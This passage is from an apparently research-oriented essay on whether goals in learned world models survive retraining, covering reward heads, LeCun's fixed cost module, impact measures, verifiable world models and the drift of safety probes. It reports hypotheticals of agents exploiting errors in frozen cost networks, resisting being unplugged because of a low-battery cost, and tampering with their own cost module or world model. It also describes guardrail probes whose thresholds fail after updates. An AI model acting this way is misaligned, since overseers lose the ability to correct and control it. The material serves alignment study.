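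The comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so its positions reveal too little about its mass to calculate the force. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion does reveal those masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. In a broader test, they trained copies of the original network on many small tasks based on the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

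Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn to group together boards that allow the same next moves. They trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This could be a problem for the robot, because a closed box looks the same in the next image whether or not there is a ball in it. Training a model only to predict the next image does little to make it distinguish the two cases.

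Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use:

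| Earlier positions available | Probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Probes for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network given a long history of positions mainly represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, while the one given only two positions represented the force, as Newton did. This is close to a working example of Quine's point, since both networks learned to predict the same orbits. However, the network with the longer history was more accurate over long periods, so training a network to predict well doesn't always favour the concept that physicists consider deeper.

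The result is consistent with the theorem about natural latents. In these simulations, the strength of the sun's pull depended only on distance, so any network that represents the planet's position contains enough information to calculate the force. The theorem is about what somebody could compute from a latent, however complicated the calculation. But a simple probe can find the concept only if the network represents it in a convenient form, and even a minor built-in prior, such as the length of the history, can change which form the network learns.

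### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

Two learners that start with different concepts may still be able to learn each other's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which had never seen a human chess game. They searched its latent state for directions that corresponded to plans, meaning reasons for a whole sequence of moves. They kept only the directions that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

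Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved. In one successful case, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, which later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the four new ones. Another concept, using extra space to make up for lost pieces, didn't seem to transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to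 factors like king safety.

The evidence is fairly weak. The percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and no group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers had removed concepts that another program couldn't learn, so the results don't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero represents. Even so, they suggest that a learner can acquire a concept missing from its ontology.

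Chess is a favourable case because the players and AlphaZero have the same board, rules and aim, and anyone can test a suggested move by playing on. With the robot, the engineer has to teach the machine a goal instead of learning from it, and there is no comparable test of whether the robot has learned what the engineer means by "in the box".

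## What are goals attached to in current learned systems, and does the attachment last?

To give a learned system a goal, an engineer has to connect the goal to something the system computes. In current agents with world models, this is usually a network that predicts reward from the latent state, or the distance between a predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. LeCun has proposed a module that scores the latent state and never learns. Other researchers propose having people write or check the world model itself, or stating the goal in ordinary language. Further training can break most of these connections, but some are easier to repair than others.

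### Reward heads

In Dreamer, the goal comes from outside the agent. The environment supplies a reward after each step, and a network called the reward head learns to predict it from the two parts of the latent state, the memory h and the description of the present moment z:

predicted reward at time t = R(hₜ, zₜ)

As *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains, the program trains the reward head together with the rest of the world model, so the head can adjust as the latent state changes. When the agent practises on predicted latent states, it uses the rewards the head predicts because it gets no real ones.

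The robot's engineer still has to produce the reward. In a simulator, a program can check the ball's coordinates. In a real room, the engineer might put a scale under the box. The head then learns whatever in the latent state correlates with the right reading, so it could score a stone of the same weight as highly as the ball.

A deployed robot may get no reward signal. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) trains Dreamer 3 in simulation under widely varied conditions, then updates only the transition dynamics after deployment. If a joint wears out, for example, the robot can learn the new effects of its movements while the encoder and reward head stay fixed.

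This protects the goal by limiting what the robot can learn. It can revise its predictions about how a ball rolls, but its encoder can't learn to represent half a ball if the simulation never contained one. The protection may also be incomplete, because the reward head takes the memory h as input, and that input could shift if the updates change the network that computes h.

### Distance to a picture

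DINO-WM and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 plan towards a goal picture and don't need a reward. The planner looks for actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖predicted latent state after a_T − E(goal picture)‖

where E is the encoder. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, LeCun describes planning in general this way, as choosing a target state and searching for the interventions that lead to it.

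A goal stored as an image is easier to reuse after the encoder is retrained than one stored as a latent state. Engineers can encode the same image again to get a target in the new representation, but a latent state saved from the old encoder could be meaningless in the new representation.

However, the distance counts everything the encoder represents, including things the engineer doesn't care about. Suppose one plan leaves the ball just outside the box but otherwise matches the photograph, for a distance of 2. Another plan puts the ball in the box but pushes the box sideways, for a distance of 5. The planner chooses the first. The lid also causes trouble, because a photograph of a closed box doesn't show whether the ball is inside, while a photograph of the ball in an open box makes an open lid part of the goal.

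"Keep the ball in the box" also has to hold the whole time, but the formula scores only the end of the plan. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun presented a design that handles this by applying a task cost to the final predicted state and guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way. Putting the ball in the box would be a task, and keeping it there would be a guardrail. LeCun's example of a task cost is the distance to Paris for a traveller starting from an office in New York. The slides contain no comparable example of a guardrail.

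### LeCun's fixed cost module

The lecture builds on LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes an agent made of several modules. A perception module produces the present latent state, and a world model predicts future ones. An intrinsic cost module turns each state into a single number for how bad it is, and the agent searches for actions that keep the total low. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the cost function is known, so the agent can calculate the cost of an action without taking it.

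The intrinsic cost module is hard-wired. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, a low battery and the pain of nearby people, among other things. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A "configurator" can adjust the cost module for different tasks. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, this adjustment is the only way people could change what the agent pursues.

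LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". An agent that could train its own cost module could get the lowest possible cost by making the module output zero for everything. Making the module immutable rules this out, at least if the agent can't tamper with its own hardware or code.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the paper leaves the hard part undone. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tries to fill in the missing details. Suppose people rate video frames on questions such as whether somebody nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. Byrnes describes two ways in which this could go wrong:

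- The frozen network has to generalize from the rated frames to everything the agent will ever encounter.
- The critic has to generalize from costs it has observed to the costs of plans that nobody has tried.

Both problems get worse because the agent searches for good scores. Byrnes imagines an agent that likes watching films of happy people and discovers while editing them that certain odd textures score extremely well. The textures mean nothing to a person, but they trigger an error in the frozen network. A frozen "ball in box" network could have a similar weakness, such as scoring a pattern on the floor of the box more highly than any ball.

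Byrnes worries about other parts of LeCun's proposal for a different reason. A cost for a low battery would give an agent an incentive to stop people from unplugging its charger, whatever else it cares about. Byrnes doesn't claim that the design is hopeless, and says that good enough tools for interpreting the critic could bypass both generalization problems by letting engineers check directly what the agent is aiming for.

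### A fixed module reading a changing state

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost module reads latent variables, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first problem but would make rating harder, because people would have to label internal states they can't read. He added that the latent variables keep changing as the world model learns, while the module that reads them is supposed to stay the same.

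A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, and the first is 1 when the ball is in the box and 0 when it isn't. The fixed module computes

cost = 1 − z₁

Further training moves the information about the ball to z₂ and uses z₁ to represent whether the lamp is on. The cost module is immutable, but that fixes only its formula, not what the formula refers to. The robot now has an incentive to switch on the lamp, and the ball no longer affects its cost.

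A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that "immutable" just means learning very slowly. If the world model also learned slowly, the cost module, interpretability tools and people's understanding could all keep up with it. The commenter suggests that the most abstract parts of the world model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That might work, but it gives up much of the advantage of a system that learns. Engineers could instead update the cost module together with the world model, but they would then have to check that each update preserves the goal, which immutability was meant to make unnecessary.

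Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes adding an "altruism controller" that tracks how much of a plan's score usually comes from concern for people and how much from things like power and resources. If a plan depends unusually heavily on the latter, the agent stops and reconsiders. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. The paper also suggests extra critics that check plans against human standards in fields such as ethics and physics. A commenter replied that they had no idea what code to write for these critics, even if only one person's opinions counted.

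These proposals could improve the agent's goals, but they don't solve the problem with the lamp. The altruism controller relies on the same costs, so if the costs no longer refer to the right things, its records will be wrong too.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* offers a more hopeful argument. It suggests that because LeCun's agent makes explicit plans, people could inspect the predicted states and block a plan that leads to a catastrophe. To do this, they would need to understand the latent state. One commenter asks how anybody could reliably point to something in a world model that may be a "shifting inscrutable mess". Engineers at least know where to look, because the world model is separate from the goal, but the predicted states are still unlabelled numbers.

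### Limiting side effects

Researchers have also tried to specify what a system should leave alone. An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world more than necessary, so that a robot told to keep the ball in the box doesn't pour concrete over it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several versions. In one, designers choose features φ₁ to φ_N, such as the positions of important objects. The penalty is the expected size of the largest difference between these features and their values in a baseline world, for example one in which the agent did nothing:

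impact = E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(actual state) − φᵢ(baseline state)|]

The measured impact depends heavily on the ontology. If the features are the positions of the ball, the box and the lamp, closing the lid has no impact. If they are the positions of individual air molecules, closing the lid may have about as much impact as breaking the lamp, because either action soon sends some molecules to completely different places. Naiff and Goel note that every action makes a large difference at the level of atoms, so the measure works only if designers choose features that people care about.

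They also let the agent estimate the features with its own world model, as a robot with a camera would have to. The penalty can then change whenever the model does. In a footnote, they assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its world model to make its impact look small.

Another version measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals. If Qᵢ(a) is the value the agent could achieve on goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

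impact = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(∅)|

Suppose the other goals are to switch on the lamp, to put a toy car in the box and to put the ball on a shelf, with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 if the robot does nothing. Gluing the lid shut leaves the lamp goal at 0.8 but lowers the other two to 0.1 each. The impact is the total drop of 1.0 divided by the original total of 2.0, or 0.5. Closing the lid normally might lower those two by only 0.05 each, for an impact of 0.05. This version doesn't need a list of features, but the other goals must refer to states of the world model, so an ontology shift can detach them just as it can detach the main goal.

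### A world model that people can check

People could write or audit the world model, so that "ball" and "box" keep the meanings they were given, instead of searching for the ball in a learned latent state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The robot's specification might require the chance of the ball leaving the box within an hour to be below 1%.

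An AI system could draft the world model and human experts could audit it, much as a language model writes the programs in PoE-World. The controller can even be an opaque neural network, since the verifier checks its behaviour rather than its internal representations. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

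A proof covers only the model, however. If the model assumes a rigid box and the real box has a soft cardboard base, the ball can fall out even though the proof is correct. Critics doubt that anybody can write a model of the physical world that is accurate enough for the proof to matter, and past attempts to write such knowledge by hand, including Davis and colleagues' container rules, support that doubt. Using machines to write models faster would reduce the labour, but somebody would still have to notice what was missing.

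The approach is probably most useful where a model can be both readable and accurate, as in a factory cell with a few known machines. An engineer can also leave a margin for error by, say, requiring the proof to hold for a range of box strengths. While the robot runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with the sensor readings and switch to a simple backup controller if they disagree. The monitor would catch many false models, but not one that predicts as well as AIXI-atomic's.

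### Goals in words

Engineers can also tell a language-based agent to keep the ball in the box, without defining anything. Like a photograph, the sentence can be reused after a software update, when the new model reads it again. What the sentence refers to depends on how the model has learned to use the words. This is an advantage over a list of type-6 atoms, because a model trained on a lot of text has met many uses of "in the box", including unusual ones. But the next version may treat a ball on the rim differently, and engineers can't tell this from the sentence, which hasn't changed.

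Words also have to connect to what the camera shows. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) uses a single vision-language model to predict the world and choose actions, and ties the model's latent states to those of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. A fixed reference like this might help keep a goal attached while the rest of the model learns, but it has the same limit as DINO-WM's frozen encoder.

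Anthropic has tried to give its model Claude much broader goals in words, through a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues report that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, reduced misbehaviour in quite different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In these experiments, explanations seem to generalize better than examples of the right answer. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour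 only in narrow contexts. None of this work tested whether a goal survives a change in the model's ontology.

### Do probes survive further training?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a goal specified in a world model still refers to the same things after the model goes through an ontology shift. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers train a network further and test whether a probe or reward head fitted earlier still works. Most of the work on probes uses language models.

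In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had two successors, one that its developer had trained to follow instructions and one that another company had trained on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos then applied the original probes, unchanged, to the successors.

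Tsatsos also measured the concept vector for harm, which is the direction from the average latent state of safe requests to that of unsafe ones. It had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing), changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across two sets of prompts.

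A probe can still work after a concept vector rotates because it measures only one direction. If the vector turns by an angle θ, the separation between the two groups along the old direction should shrink to cos θ times its original size. For the reasoning models, cos θ was 0.82 to 0.86, but the measured factor was higher, at 0.88 to 0.98. The groups moved slightly closer together along the old direction but overlapped little more than before.

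Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the opposite. Probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a result in between. It followed a probe for information given in the prompt while a language model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

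| Study | Further training | Unchanged probe | Refitted or realigned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Instruction tuning or training on a stronger model's answers | Almost no loss | Not needed |
| Dingeto | 1,500 more steps | Near chance | Full recovery in all nine cases |
| *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* | Reinforcement learning on code | Fell from 0.864 to 0.714 | Fell from 0.864 to 0.792 |

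How much a probe drifts presumably depends on how much the training changes the model, so no single result gives a general rate. What the model learns also matters. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, while safety fine-tuning left a probe for refusals comparatively stable. If the same holds for world models, giving a robot extra practice with boxes might be especially likely to make its old "in the box" probe less reliable.

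### Repairing the connection

The information usually remains in the model after a probe fails, but in a different form. Dingeto recovered it without any new labels by running the same inputs through the old and new models and fitting a conversion between their latent states:

old latent state ≈ A × new latent state + b

The old probe then reads the converted state. Rotation alone restored about half of what the probe had lost, so the new representation had also been stretched or sheared. This conversion is much easier to find than de Blanc's map, because each input gives a matched pair of states.

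Such a conversion also preserves the old probe's mistakes. If the old probe mistook a photograph of the ball for the ball, the converted probe probably will too. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so part of what survived the change of model was attached to how requests sounded rather than to whether they were harmful.

Refitting doesn't always recover everything either. In the reinforcement-learning study, the unchanged probe lost 0.150 and the refitted one 0.072, so about half of the loss remained. The results don't show whether the model discarded some of the information or only made it harder for a linear probe to read.

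Even a probe that ranks situations correctly can fail as a guardrail. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that refitting probes after an update typically changed their AUC by no more than 0.01, but the old alarm threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. Suppose the robot's probe gives 0.8 when the ball is in the box and 0.3 when it's out, and an alarm sounds below 0.5. If an update adds 0.3 to every score, they become 1.1 and 0.6, so the alarm never sounds even though the ranking is still correct. The update would make a rule such as "never let the score fall below 0.5" useless, but it wouldn't affect a planner that only compares scores.

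Dingeto's main proposal is to prevent drift instead of repairing it. The method adds small heads to the network during training, each of which has to predict a chosen fact from the latent state:

loss = ordinary loss + w × error of the heads

Training updates the heads and the network together, much as in Dreamer. In a language model with 160 million parameters, newly fitted probes read 64 chosen facts with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the heads. But when Dingeto used 512 facts, most of them rare, the heads got a low error by always predicting "absent", and new probes could not detect the facts. Weighting rare and common cases equally fixed this. A reward head for "the ball has escaped" could fail in the same way if the ball rarely escapes during training.

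### Reward heads in a world model that keeps learning

In the experiment closest to the robot's situation, Nijjer (2026, *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*) trained Dreamer 3 agents on four small grid-world tasks, one after another. The agents stored all their past experience, and the world model kept training on it. To test whether the reward head retained what it had learned about an old task, Nijjer measured the gap between its average predictions for successful steps and for unrewarded ones. Nijjer measured this gap just after the agent learned the task and again at the end, then compared the two.

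For the task that agents kept forgetting, the ratio was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 in three runs, so the reward head had lost essentially nothing. But the agents' scores on the same task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. The world model still accurately represented what counted as success, but the part of the agent that chooses actions no longer achieved it.

The head stayed accurate on old situations because it kept training on stored experience, which paired those situations with their original rewards. This training corrected for drift in the latent state. When Nijjer removed the stored experience and froze the action-choosing network while the world model learned a second task, scores on the first task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. With that network free to learn, the scores were 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12, so freezing it did not help preserve performance on the first task.

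This is the best available evidence on LeCun's immutable module, and it supports Byrnes's objection. It is indirect, because Nijjer froze a network that chooses actions, and nobody has reported the same test with a frozen reward head or cost module. But a cost module reads the same kind of latent state, so there's little reason to expect it to do better without some way to track the drift.

Nijjer also showed that the surviving reward head could still guide behaviour. With the world model frozen, the agent imagined attempts at the forgotten task, scored them with the model's reward and value predictions, and learned to copy the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs without new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined data failed in all three.

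The grading was harder to get right than the memory. In a task with lava, 99.7% of imagined attempts ended within the agent's 15-step lookahead, but the first scoring formula kept counting predicted value after the end, in latent states the model had never trained on. As a result, 10–38% of the attempts the agent copied walked into the lava. The first correction caused the opposite problem on longer tasks, where attempts that wandered with a high predicted value outranked attempts that reached the goal. The final rule ranks attempts with enough predicted reward along the way above those predicted to earn it only later. This is at least a small real example of Byrnes's worry that critics will misjudge unfamiliar plans, although here the designer found and fixed the errors.

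The experiments used a small model, three runs per test and worlds made of squares. Each task's rewards also kept the same meaning throughout. The latent state changed, but the environment still defined success, and no new kind of thing appeared for the reward head to score.

### Updating the robot

The results so far suggest that engineers who want to retrain the robot's world model without losing the goal should keep recordings in which they know where the ball was. Some should show the lid closing and later opening, because only the opening reveals whether the ball was inside. After the update, the engineers run the recordings through the new model, refit the reward head or probe, and set any alarm threshold again. If they've kept the old model, they can also fit a conversion between the two models' latent states and look for recordings on which the converted old probe and the refitted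 one disagree.

This should handle an update that only moves the information about the ball. It won't help if the new predictor loses track of the ball when the lid closes, since the head would have nothing to read. But the recordings would at least expose the failure before the robot went back to work.

The recordings are less useful when the new model makes a distinction that the old one didn't. Suppose the retrained model can represent a ball that has split in two, but no recording shows one. A refitted reward head could get every recording right and still assign two halves in the box any reward from 0 to 1, depending on how it generalizes. The engineers can fix this by adding recordings of broken balls with the rewards they want, but only if they anticipate the case before the robot faces it.
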